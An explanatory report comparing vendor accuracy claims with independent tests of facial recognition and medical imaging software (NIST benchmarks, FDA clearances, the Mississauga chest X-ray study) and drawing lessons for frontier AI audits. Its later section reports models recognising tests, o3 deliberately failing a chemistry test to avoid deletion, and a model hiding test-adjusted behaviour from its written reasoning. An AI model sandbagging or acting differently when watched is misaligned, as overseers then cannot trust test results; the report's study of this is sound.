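# Vendor accuracy claims and independent tests in facial recognition and medical imaging, and what they imply for frontier AI

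## How accuracy is claimed and how it is checked

Facial recognition, medical image analysis and automated defect detection programs use machine learning to decide whether a picture or sensor signal shows a particular thing, such as a known face, a tumour or a crack. The companies that sell these programs publish figures for how often they are right. Government laboratories, hospitals and academic researchers have tested many of the same programs on their own data and have often obtained worse figures. The size of the gap is hard to determine because "accuracy" can refer to several quantities, and a seller may choose the one that makes its program look best.

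Developers of the most capable AI models run safety tests on their own products and report the results, and everyone else has to decide how far to rely on those results. Facial recognition and medical imaging, where outsiders have checked sellers' numbers, may offer some guidance. A vendor claim is a figure or statement about a system's performance from the company that makes or sells it. An independent test is a measurement by a body that neither makes nor sells the system and that controls the test data.

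### The systems

Face recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares templates to produce similarity scores. One-to-one matching, or verification, compares two pictures to decide whether they show the same person, as a passport gate does. One-to-many matching, or identification, compares one picture with every picture in a database, called the gallery. Identification is harder because the software must give every face in the gallery a low score when the person is not there, as NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) points out. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government laboratory that runs the best-known public tests of face algorithms.

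Medical detection software marks parts of an X-ray, mammogram or CT scan that may be abnormal, so that a clinician looks at them. Related products move suspected emergencies to the front of the reading queue or suggest a diagnosis. In the United States, these products need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports over 1,600 authorised AI-based devices, with more in radiology than in any other specialty.

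In factories, cameras photograph parts on the production line and software rejects the ones that look flawed. In pipelines, a tool travels along the inside and records magnetic or ultrasonic signals, which software and analysts use to infer where the wall has corroded or cracked. People can often check these results afterwards by cutting the part open or digging up the pipe. But digging is expensive, so operators seldom check the places where the software reported no damage.

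Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models available, such as those built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Because they perform many tasks, no single accuracy figure can describe them. Their developers publish capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, and safety evaluations, which test whether it could cause serious harm or whether its safeguards hold. The scores depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation lowers the score, which makes a model look safer on a test of dangerous capability. Developers therefore have an incentive to score low on these tests, whereas facial recognition vendors need high scores to sell their algorithms.

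### Two errors and one threshold

A system that answers yes or no can miss true cases or flag non-cases, and one number cannot describe both kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Both are measured on people whose condition is already known. A doctor looking at an alarm needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct. It falls as the condition becomes rarer, even if the system's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

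In an illustrative screening programme of 10,000 scans, 1.4% show cancer, and the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The software finds 126 of the 140 cancers. It also flags 5% of the 9,860 scans without cancer, which makes 493 false alarms. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore 126 out of 619, or about 20%. Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all decisions that are right, is 94.9%, which is lower than the 98.6% that software would score if it flagged no scans at all.

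A system usually computes a score before giving a yes or no, and the threshold is the score above which it reports a match, a disease or a defect. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. The table extends the same example, with invented but plausible rates for the other settings.

| Setting (illustrative) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value | "Accuracy" |
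|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 95% | 90% | 7 | 986 | 12% | 90.1% |
| Middle threshold | 90% | 95% | 14 | 493 | 20% | 94.9% |
| High threshold | 80% | 98% | 28 | 197 | 36% | 97.7% |
| Flags nobody | 0% | 100% | 140 | 0 | none | 98.6% |

In the last column, accuracy rises with each additional missed cancer. For a rare condition, accuracy is close to useless, and a vendor who quotes it without the two error rates tells the buyer very little.

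Researchers compare systems without settling on one threshold by plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold and measuring the area under the curve, the AUC. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen diseased scan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. But a hospital has to run the software at a specific threshold, and the AUC does not show whether the vendor chose a good one. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for makers of detection software, therefore recommends including a summary of the curve in the main analysis, along with sensitivity and specificity at a clinical threshold.

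A buyer can't work out how many of a product's alarms will be correct from its sensitivity and specificity alone, because the answer also depends on how common the condition is. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* lists the test results behind the clearance of BriefCase, a product that flags suspected pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) on chest X-rays. On 139 positive and 480 negative images, it reached a sensitivity of 94.2%, a specificity of 90.8% and an AUC of 0.969. About three in four alarms were correct in that test set. If only 1.4% of patients had the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would give one correct alarm in eight. Adding extra diseased cases to a test set is legitimate, since a field trial of a rare disease may need an impractical number of patients. But the FDA warns that doctors will probably perform differently on such a test set than in ordinary practice,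 so even the sensitivity and specificity measured for doctors using the software may not hold in practice.

Face recognition has its own names for the same two errors. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for a person in the database that fail to return that person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for a person not in the database that still return a match. One-to-one matching uses the false non-match rate and the false match rate, which count single comparisons instead of whole searches. A low false match rate can still produce a high FPIR when the database is large. If an algorithm treats each comparison separately and wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, the chance of at least one false match in a database of N people is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N. For a database of a million people, that is 63%.

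A small change in the threshold can greatly change these rates. In a 2019 annex, NIST listed threshold settings for one algorithm, calibrated on white men. Lowering the threshold by about a ninth, from 3.358 to 2.987, raised the FPIR a thousandfold, from 0.0003 to 0.3.

The right setting depends on the use. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests, Grother (2026) contrasts investigations with "lights out" identification, in which the system acts on a match by itself. In an investigation, a person reviews a ranked list of candidates and no threshold applies. A detective can tolerate seven wrong faces on a list of eight, but false matches must be very rare at an unattended boarding gate.

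Press reports often give only one of the two rates. In July 2024 ID Tech Wire described an algorithm with an FNIR of 0.15%, at an FPIR of 0.001, as correct 99.85% of the time. That is the hit rate for people in the database. Suppose a station searches 100,000 passers-by against a watchlist and ten of them are on it. At those rates the system would probably find all ten but also raise about 100 false alerts, so about one alert in eleven would be right.

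### What each kind of check can establish

Every developer carries out internal validation, which means splitting a collection of images, training the software on one part and testing it on the rest. A good result shows only that the software has learned something that holds across that collection, because both parts share the collection's peculiarities. Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues list some of these peculiarities for medical images in *The Challenge Dataset* (2022): the scanners one institution uses, its mix of patients, and how its doctors define and label disease.

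External validation tests the software on data from elsewhere. Sanayei and colleagues cite an extreme case in which a COVID-19 classifier for chest X-rays lost 30 points of AUC, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance, when researchers tested it on a second data set. They also cite a count in which external validation was mentioned in the title or abstract for only 5% of published predictive models. Even a good external result may not predict performance at a given hospital, so they recommend a further local test before use.

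A vendor that does its own external validation can choose which outside hospital to use and which result to publish. An independent test removes those choices. NIST, for example, runs face recognition algorithms as vendors supply them, on photographs it keeps private. It also limits how often a developer may submit software, to slow down tuning to the test (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*).

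An independent test measures only what the tester includes. NIST tests algorithms, while an airport buys cameras, software and a procedure for the queue. In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security sent 575 volunteers in small groups past working camera systems. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that the best system identified 97.4% of people and the median one 93%, and that the cameras accounted for about 97% of the errors. A near-perfect algorithm would have improved most of those systems very little. As of 2023, the Center had found no independent body that tested face recognition across real deployments and published the results. Grother adds that NIST's benchmarks are not a certification.

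An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims and practices, and may draw on non-public information as well as tests. An auditor with enough access can find out things that outside testing would not reveal, such as whether the company ran five evaluations and published only the best, or whether the version it tested is the version it sells. Auditing an AI developer this way would require access to its internal records and to its models before release. An auditor who reads documents but runs no tests may establish only that the paperwork is in order.

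Manufacturers supply most of the evidence that regulators use to clear a device. The usual American route for medical software, 510(k) clearance, requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page describes a focused review of safety and effectiveness that includes whether the studies suited the intended use. It also states that the public summaries leave out most of the information that an application may contain. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 691 devices and found a sample size for fewer than half, with a median of 300. A manufacturer may have done a study that is missing from the summary, but buyers cannot use it if it is not public.

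*FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2026) found that 22.8% of the cleared devices it covered reported no clinical testing and relied on their similarity to an earlier product. Evidence that devices improve patients' health is even rarer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Even an accurate sensitivity figure does not show that patients benefit, because software can detect a disease reliably without improving anyone's health.

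Recalls come last, when a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product because of a fault in the detection itself or in another part, such as the display or network connection. A recall can show that a fault reached the market. The lack of one shows much less, because somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can report it, and a missed tumour may never be recognised as a software error.

### When two figures can be subtracted

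The like-for-like gap is the difference between claimed and independently measured performance on the same metric, threshold and task. The population and product version must also match, unless the effect of changing them is what is being studied. Most quoted gaps fail at least one of these conditions.

Vendors' accuracy claims often omit the metric, and many face recognition vendors advertise a rank instead. ROC (2025) announced that its algorithm was among the most accurate in the world in NIST's tests, and SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) reported Idemia's claim to first place in most of the tested scenarios. These ranks come from independent tests, but they don't show how often an algorithm errs. Paravision's *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment* (2020) reported first place worldwide on profile photographs, but also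 disclosed that the algorithm missed 39% of people at an FPIR of 0.001. Iris ID placed no higher than 112th in any category of a one-to-one test in March 2026, yet Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* gives its false non-match rate there as 1.08%, at a false match rate of one in a million. The two tasks differ too much for these figures to rank the companies against each other, but they show that an algorithm ranked first on one task can have a far higher miss rate than an algorithm ranked 112th on another.

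Medicine has a similar problem. Some studies measure the accuracy of the software alone, while others measure the accuracy of doctors with and without its help, so a hospital learns nothing by subtracting one kind of figure from the other.

Similarity scores from different algorithms have no common scale, so testers have to match thresholds by their effect. NIST notes that some developers score similarity from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and that the scale can change between versions of one product. Grother ran several algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 Paravision algorithm gave the pair 0.4118, a strong match, since fewer than five in ten million comparisons of different people would score that high. A 2014 NEC algorithm gave the pair a higher score, 0.562, but this was a failed match. Testers therefore compare miss rates (FNIR) at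 the same false alarm rate (FPIR). An FNIR measured at an FPIR of 0.001 is not directly comparable with one measured at 0.003.

Population covers who is in the pictures, how good the pictures are and, for face searches, how large the gallery is. In April 2023, the Bipartisan Policy Center counted 45 of 105 identification algorithms as more than 99% accurate when searching good-quality mugshots against a gallery of 1.6 million, at a false positive identification rate of 0.003. Only three were still that accurate when the gallery held 3 million and the photographs were taken at least twelve years apart. A vendor could truthfully quote the first result to a police force whose archive is more like the gallery in the second test.

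False alarms vary even more. In one NIST example, the FPIR for East Asian women was about 200 times that for East European women at the same fixed threshold. This was partly because the gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women, so NIST warns against applying the figures to other galleries. Errors in the test set can also shift results. When NIST (2021) corrected for unsuitable photographs in one of its sets, the measured FNIR fell for every algorithm.

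A product's name is a poor guide to its version. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) found a twentyfold difference in misses between two algorithms from the same vendor. In medicine, *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* (2023) identified eight products that their makers had improved and resubmitted to the FDA under the same name. An accurate independent test of last year's version may therefore understate the accuracy of the product now on sale.

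Chance can also produce a gap between claimed and measured accuracy. Sanayei and colleagues calculate that if a vendor claims a sensitivity of 95%, a tester needs 68 diseased cases to show that it exceeds 85%, and 203 to show that it exceeds 90%. A hospital that tries the software on thirty patients can detect only a very large shortfall.

Those calculations were for a study by Sanayei and colleagues, which compares claimed and measured accuracy more fairly than most. They ran commercial chest X-ray software, as delivered, on the 250 most recent suitable images from a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. The developer had reported a sensitivity of 95.9% and a specificity of 93.4%. The study measured 75.2% and 82.9%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 66.8% to 82.4%, so chance is unlikely to explain that drop. A different threshold cannot explain the result alone, because changing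 the threshold improves one rate at the expense of the other, and here both fell. The study deliberately used different patients from the developer's test, so the gap measures how well the claim transferred to this hospital and does not show that the developer misreported its own results.

The hospital's test may not have exactly matched the task the software was designed for. The software looks for ten kinds of abnormality in the lungs, their lining and the centre of the chest, whereas radiologists report whatever they see. The findings it missed included hardened bone. If the hospital counted such cases as abnormal, some of the 21-point fall in sensitivity comes from findings the product was never meant to detect. The paper also gives gaps of 43 to 46 points for critical, unusual and solitary findings. These are not like-for-like comparisons, because they set the developer's overall figure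 against results on images the researchers picked for their expected difficulty, but they can help a hospital decide where to be careful.

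## Three views on what the gaps mean

People draw different lessons from gaps like the one in Mississauga, where chest X-ray software fell well short of its developer's figures. On the verification view, nobody should rely on a developer's figure until an outsider has checked it. On the conditions view, both figures may well be right for the patients they were measured on, and it is a mistake to expect one to predict the other. On the disanalogy view, X-ray software differs so much from general-purpose frontier models that the gap is little evidence about the safety tests AI developers run. These labels are shorthand, and several of the people below accept parts of more than one view.

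### The verification view

Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser, and in January 2026 he launched AVERI, a nonprofit that advocates outside audits of frontier AI developers. He told Fortune that the companies "kind of write their own rules" (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). He compared AI models with vacuum cleaners, whose batteries are tested against safety standards by independent laboratories, so buyers don't have to take the manufacturer's word that the machine won't catch fire.

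Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fuller case in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They write that companies "grading their own homework" has a "checkered track record in many industries", but their main argument is that outsiders see too little. A developer's public report rarely gives the exact test conditions, and readers can't tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. More openness would only partly help, because some details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They therefore want auditors who can examine the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do.

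This argument holds even if everyone is honest. Suppose a product's true sensitivity is 85%, and its maker tests it at five hospitals with 50 diseased patients each. The best of the five results will average about 91% by chance alone. A company that publishes only that result has reported a real measurement but overstated the product's sensitivity by about six points, and readers have no way of knowing about the other four results.

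In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) studied 950 devices cleared in the United States and found more recalls among those with no reported clinical validation. They suggest that the FDA could require prospective evaluation, in which a device is tested on new patients as they come in, or issue clearances "that lapse without confirmatory data". Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, said in a statement that "we've got to test them on real people" (Optometry Times, 2025).

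Lee and colleagues ask for less than Brundage does. Under their proposal, a manufacturer could run the prospective trial itself, and the regulator would judge the results. This would produce better evidence but leave the manufacturer in charge of the measurement.

Supporters of outside checks also disagree about who should choose the checker. Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says that letting developers pick their own auditors creates a conflict of interest. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own money when they judge the risk. Brundage and colleagues share the concern but propose rules to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor.

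Timing is a harder problem for this view. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it. Someone who refused to rely on any version until an outsider had checked it might never use the current one. They propose combining periodic deep audits with continuous automated monitoring, but concede the most demanding levels of audit they describe are not yet feasible.

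### The conditions view

The Security Industry Association, a trade body for companies that sell security technology, says that face recognition accuracy depends most on how the image is captured, including its focus, blur and the angle of the face. Its *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021) disputes several well-known poor results, arguing that the testers used the wrong settings or tested the wrong thing. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and reported 28 false matches. The Association objects that the ACLU accepted matches at a confidence level of 80%, while Amazon recommended 99% for police work. It also points out that *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study that critics of face recognition often cite, tested whether software could tell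 men from women, a different task from matching two pictures of one person.

The point about *Gender Shades* is correct, so one cannot subtract that study's error rates from any vendor's matching accuracy. The objection to the ACLU's test is weaker because it matters only if police use the threshold Amazon recommends, and many investigations use no threshold.

The Association had already stated the general principle in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*: "Accuracy rates should always be considered in application-specific contexts." One of its examples is a flight with 250 passengers. At a false match rate of one in a million, an outsider at the gate has a 0.025% chance of matching someone on that flight, but would have a 63% chance of matching someone in a database of a million people. Both figures describe the algorithm equally well.

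The Association's members profit from this reading, but people who don't sell the technology have reached a similar one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes modern systems as highly accurate when people cooperate, as at a passport check, and much less accurate on surveillance images, where performance is also harder to measure. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. The police could not have judged how far to trust that match from an accuracy figure based on passport photographs, even one reported honestly.

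NIST is similarly cautious about its own tests. In 2021 it simulated boarding for 567 flights of 420 passengers each. With one stored photograph per passenger, the most accurate algorithm recognised everyone on 428 flights. With an average of six each, the best result rose to 545, so airlines could greatly reduce errors by storing more photographs. But the simulation used existing photographs, so it could not show how an airport's own equipment would perform. "We do not focus on cameras, which are an influential variable," said Grother, who advised officials to run further tests with the actual equipment in the place it would be used.

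Medical statisticians take the argument furthest. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can ever finish validating a model that estimates a patient's risk of a disease or an outcome, because patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure things differently, and both change over time. One model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 had an average AUC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, but in a new group its AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 (poor) to 0.87 (good).

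A model's accuracy can fall as much over time as it does when the model is used in a new place. Between 2001 and 2011, EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated the risk to patients in Britain and Ireland. At the start of that period it predicted that 5.6% would die, and 4.1% did. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. It still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, so its AUC, which measures only ranking, would not have revealed the problem.

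These findings also count against a simple form of the verification view. If performance varies this much, the next hospital can learn little from one successful outside test. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it, and repeat the test regularly. The hospital can first record the model's outputs without showing them to doctors, and compare them with what turns out to be true. Youssef and colleagues add that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, people should ask how that was possible, given how differently hospitals in those cities work.

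Radiologists have begun to adopt this approach. The American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) announces guidance that imaging centres should test software locally before deployment, watch for declining performance and decide in advance when to stop using it. Christoph Wald, a senior officer of the College, told Radiology Business (*American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI*) that software may not work in a given practice as it did in testing before sale.

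Both camps would approve of a hospital testing a product on its own patients, since that counts as an independent test. They disagree about what a bad result means and who should pay for the test. Supporters of verification take a bad result as a reason to doubt the developer's other figures, and want the test done before the product is sold. Supporters of the conditions view take it as a fact about one site, and think every site needs its own test. Testing at every site is expensive when the disease is rare. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in its smaller group, which for a rare disease is the group that has it. If 1.4% of scans show cancer, a hospital would need more than 7,000 scans to find 100 cancers.

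The conditions view also gives vendors an easy excuse, because no two tests are identical and they can always blame a bad result on some difference. The excuse becomes unconvincing only if the vendor has stated in advance where its figure should hold, at what threshold and for which people. Even the Security Industry Association has misstated a threshold. Its article credits the leading algorithm with 99.94% accuracy "at a false negative error rate of 0.0001%". A false negative rate that low would mean an accuracy of 99.9999%, so the 0.0001% must be the false match rate, as a later note in the article indicates. The Association does support outside measurement. It praises NIST's "apples to apples" comparisons and asks Congress to give NIST's testing programmes more resources.

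### The disanalogy view

There are two separate arguments that older systems are a poor guide to frontier AI, one about access and the other about models that recognise tests.

The access argument starts from the difficulty of elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. To test a face recognition algorithm, NIST needs only a set of photographs and a record of who is in them. A frontier model may show a dangerous ability only after weeks of work or further training. Its developer has the staff, the computing power and versions of the model without safeguards, while an outsider using the public product may miss the ability. In that case the gap between the two scores would reflect the weakness of the outside test, and the developer's score would be more accurate.

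The nearest published position comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) states that internal teams "possess deep knowledge of their systems" and that outside assessments complement internal safety work but do not replace it. It adds that few organisations can do them rigorously and securely, and that companies may be unable to share everything needed to repeat a test exactly. But the Forum does not claim that developers measure their own models best. It reports that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find subtle but important problems, which can include mistakes in how the developer ran the tests.

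Even if developers' greater access lets them measure a dangerous ability better than outsiders can, it doesn't make them more willing to report it, so it isn't enough reason to take their word. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access too. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if assessors without access mark a company down for refusing it, the company can reply that the assessors have no idea what is going on.

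The other argument is about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2025), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, showed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 a transcript from a real test and asked what the conversation was for. The model almost always identified it as a test of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in use, or may hide what it can do. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 came across a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test.

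*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, concludes that without countermeasures, evaluation awareness undermines what anyone can infer from a test. The countermeasures it surveys include making tests resemble ordinary use and keeping information about them out of the training data. Independent testing does not solve the problem by itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main concern about the alignment assessment was evaluation awareness, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, another LessWrong post. METR answered "Uncertain" to the claim that the model could not be hiding misaligned goals.

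A defender of the disanalogy view could build on this work, though none of these writers argues that the history of face recognition or medical imaging is irrelevant. A face recognition algorithm applies the same calculation to a photograph from NIST as to one from an airport, so testing it outside the company removes much of what could go wrong with a vendor's figure. With a frontier model, tests inside and outside the company may share the same fault.

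That argument doesn't support developers' own figures, since a model can recognise its developer's tests too, but it does strengthen the case for access. The LessWrong post reports that Anthropic's Mythos model recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without showing this in its written reasoning, and that researchers found this only by examining the model's internal workings. Outsiders who can only send a model questions and read its answers could not have found it.

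### Four questions that divide the views

1. **How large are the gaps?** If vendor and outside figures usually agree once the metric, threshold and task match, then checking is a precaution that seldom changes a decision. If drops like the 21 points in Mississauga are common, buyers who rely on the vendor's figure will often choose badly.

2. **Why do they arise?** Different patients and cameras call for testing at the place of use, while selective reporting calls for someone other than the vendor to choose what gets published. The direction of the gap can't settle the matter. Selective reporting makes outside results look worse, but so does ordinary development, because a vendor's test data usually resemble its training data.

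3. **Does outside testing improve products?** The case for verification is stronger if vendors fix the faults that testers find. It is weaker if they only learn to do well on the test, or if their products would have improved just as fast without it.

4. **Does the record transfer to frontier AI?** Face recognition vendors and AI developers have opposite incentives on scores, but the record could still be a useful guide if gaps come mainly from who chooses and reports the tests, since AI developers make those choices too. It would be a poor guide if the main problems are weak elicitation and models that recognise tests, which have no close counterpart in the older systems.

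## Facial recognition: claims against government tests

Face recognition allows an unusually fair comparison of claims with tests, because dozens of vendors submit their software to the same laboratory, NIST. Vendors often advertise their NIST results, and when they quote them correctly, there is no gap between the claim and the test. Buyers can still be misled, because the vendor chooses which result to quote, and because the software may perform very differently at another threshold or on other people's faces.

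### How NIST runs its tests

NIST calls the programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Older reports use its former name, the Face Recognition Vendor Test. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, a separate programme now covers software that only analyses faces, for example to estimate someone's age.

Companies submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on its private photographs from government work: police mugshots, portraits from immigration benefit applications, visa photographs and pictures of travellers entering the United States. All but the border pictures mostly meet photographic standards, since those are taken quickly and in varying conditions.

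For a one-to-many test, NIST loads a gallery of people into the software and runs two batches of searches, one for people in the gallery and one for people who are not. It sets the threshold at the score where a chosen share of the second batch wrongly returns someone. That share is 0.3% in the main identification test, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*. NIST then applies the threshold to the first batch to calculate the FNIR.

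NIST also ranks algorithms by how they perform without a threshold, as in police investigations. In one-to-one tests, the default threshold allows about one false match per million pairs of different people.

NIST sets no pass mark and publishes the error rates of good and bad algorithms alike. The algorithms are prototypes, which the company may not yet sell in that form. A buyer can therefore conclude from the claim "NIST-tested" only that the company took part.

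NIST's tests also don't check the thresholds that developers recommend, which police forces and airports often use. NIST sets its own threshold for each algorithm, based on how the algorithm scores on NIST's photographs. Developers usually calibrate their recommended thresholds in internal trials. NIST warns that if those trials included different people from those the customer will search for, false matches may be more common than the customer expects. It suggests testing the installed system with large batches of searches and setting the threshold based on the group with the highest FPIR.

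Critics have complained that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. NIST concedes that it doesn't hold pictures with every possible defect, but replies that high false match rates occur even with excellent portraits, and that poor pictures may raise or lower those rates depending on the algorithm. The criticism is stronger for misses, which do increase when pictures are poor. NIST (2020) itself cautioned that the lowest error rates came from good photographs of cooperative people, and that many algorithms did not achieve those rates.

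### Where the algorithms stand in 2026

More than 350 algorithms appeared in the one-to-one results of March 2026. Biometric Update listed QazSmartVision, STCon, Viante, Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics among the most accurate. A new algorithm from ROC had the fourth-lowest miss rate on pairs of mugshots and the fifth-lowest on pairs of border photographs. It came 14th on visa photographs with the head turned 45 degrees or more.

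Biometric Update placed Iris ID's algorithm just ahead of the middle of the field. Its miss rate was 1.08%, so it failed to recognise about one genuine pair in 93. Most travellers it missed at a passport gate could try again, so a middling algorithm may be adequate there.

The best one-to-many algorithms miss very few people when the photographs are good. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that in 2025 NEC's algorithm missed 0.07% of people, or seven in 10,000, in a gallery of 12 million mugshots, the best result in the world at the time. At the standard threshold, 10,000 searches for people outside the gallery would also produce about 30 false matches.

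In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had ranked first in every mugshot identification category, including the gallery of 12 million. It also reported over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 algorithm when matching visa and border photographs, but gave no error rate. If the older algorithm had missed 0.1% of people, a 40% reduction would prevent four misses in 10,000 searches. That could matter to a border agency with millions of travellers but might go unnoticed at a small airport.

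### How several companies can come first

The one-to-many test covers eight scenarios, which differ in the kind of photograph, the size of the gallery or the years between pictures. NIST ranks the algorithms in each scenario with and without a threshold, so there are 16 possible first places, not counting the one-to-one test. In one edition's rankings with a threshold, NEC led four scenarios and Cloudwalk and SenseTime led two each, so all three companies could truthfully advertise a first place.

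A company can also rank higher by limiting which competitors it compares itself with. In March 2025 ROC (2025) announced that it ranked first in accuracy for law enforcement, border security and travel, and said it outperformed "global competitors". Biometric Update's *ROC biometrics post 'best in the West' accuracy on latest NIST FRTE* reported that ROC was first at matching mugshots and at matching visa photographs with border pictures, but second among Western providers on average error across all the one-to-many benchmarks. The choice of competitors matters because NEC, a Japanese company, had the world's best result on the largest mugshot gallery that year. By September 2025 ROC was describing itself as the leading American-made option.

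Innovatrics, a Slovakian company, came tenth in a border control scenario in November 2024. Biometric Update's *New algorithms shuffle NIST 1:N facial recognition leaderboard* reports that this placed it among the top three providers of automated biometric identification systems, behind NEC and Idemia. That ranking excludes developers that don't sell such systems. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* claims the best results among algorithms with the same template size, which is the amount of memory used to store each face. Neurotechnology's algorithm missed 0.65% of people, more than five times the overall leader's 0.12%.

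Each of these companies could make its claim using real numbers. A police force could check any of the claims in a few minutes by opening NIST's table, finding the scenario closest to its own work and comparing miss rates there. The default page lists only each developer's most accurate algorithm, so the force would also need to look up the version it is being offered in the fuller list. The ranks do not show how an algorithm's error rates differ between groups of people, and algorithms vary much more in that respect.

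### Who gets the false matches

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) compared error rates by sex, age, and race or country of birth. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

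The study applied each algorithm's threshold equally to everyone, as nearly all working systems do, because the software usually can't adjust the threshold to the person in the picture. Most academic studies had compared groups' miss rates at equal false positive rates. That in effect gives each group its own threshold and hides the differences in false positive rates, which are larger than the differences in miss rates.

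On good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China, however, had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces used in training matter. NIST names under-representation in training data as a possible cause of the differences. Women had more false positives than men, and children and the elderly had more than the middle-aged.

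Misses followed a different pattern, which varied with photo quality. On American mugshots, white and African American people had the lowest miss rates. On the lower-quality border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher miss rates. Better lighting and camera angles can therefore reduce the differences in miss rates between groups, but they will do little about false matches, which occur because an algorithm scores two different people's faces as similar.

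Vendors replied that the differences looked large only as ratios. A false match rate of one in 10,000 is a hundred times a rate of one in a million, for example, but both are very low. The Security Industry Association and others in the industry pointed out that only four of 116 one-to-one algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group.

That is a fair answer for unlocking a phone, where the software makes a single comparison, but not for searches, where false matches increase with the size of the gallery. NIST gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against 500 known cheats. With a false match rate of one in a million, the casino would get about five false alarms a day. At one in 10,000, it would get nearly 490. At 1%, the rate the industry treated as reassuringly low, about 99% of innocent visitors would match somebody. Some search algorithms avoid this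 by keeping false alarms roughly constant as the gallery grows, so they need their own tests.

The Association's stronger point is that the study found some one-to-many algorithms that were highly accurate and had no detectable differences in false positives between groups. The Association counts six suppliers of such algorithms, including some that served the FBI and US Customs and Border Protection. A buyer who chose well could therefore have avoided large differences between groups even in 2019. Grother and colleagues told system owners to "know their algorithm", preferably by measuring it on their own pictures.

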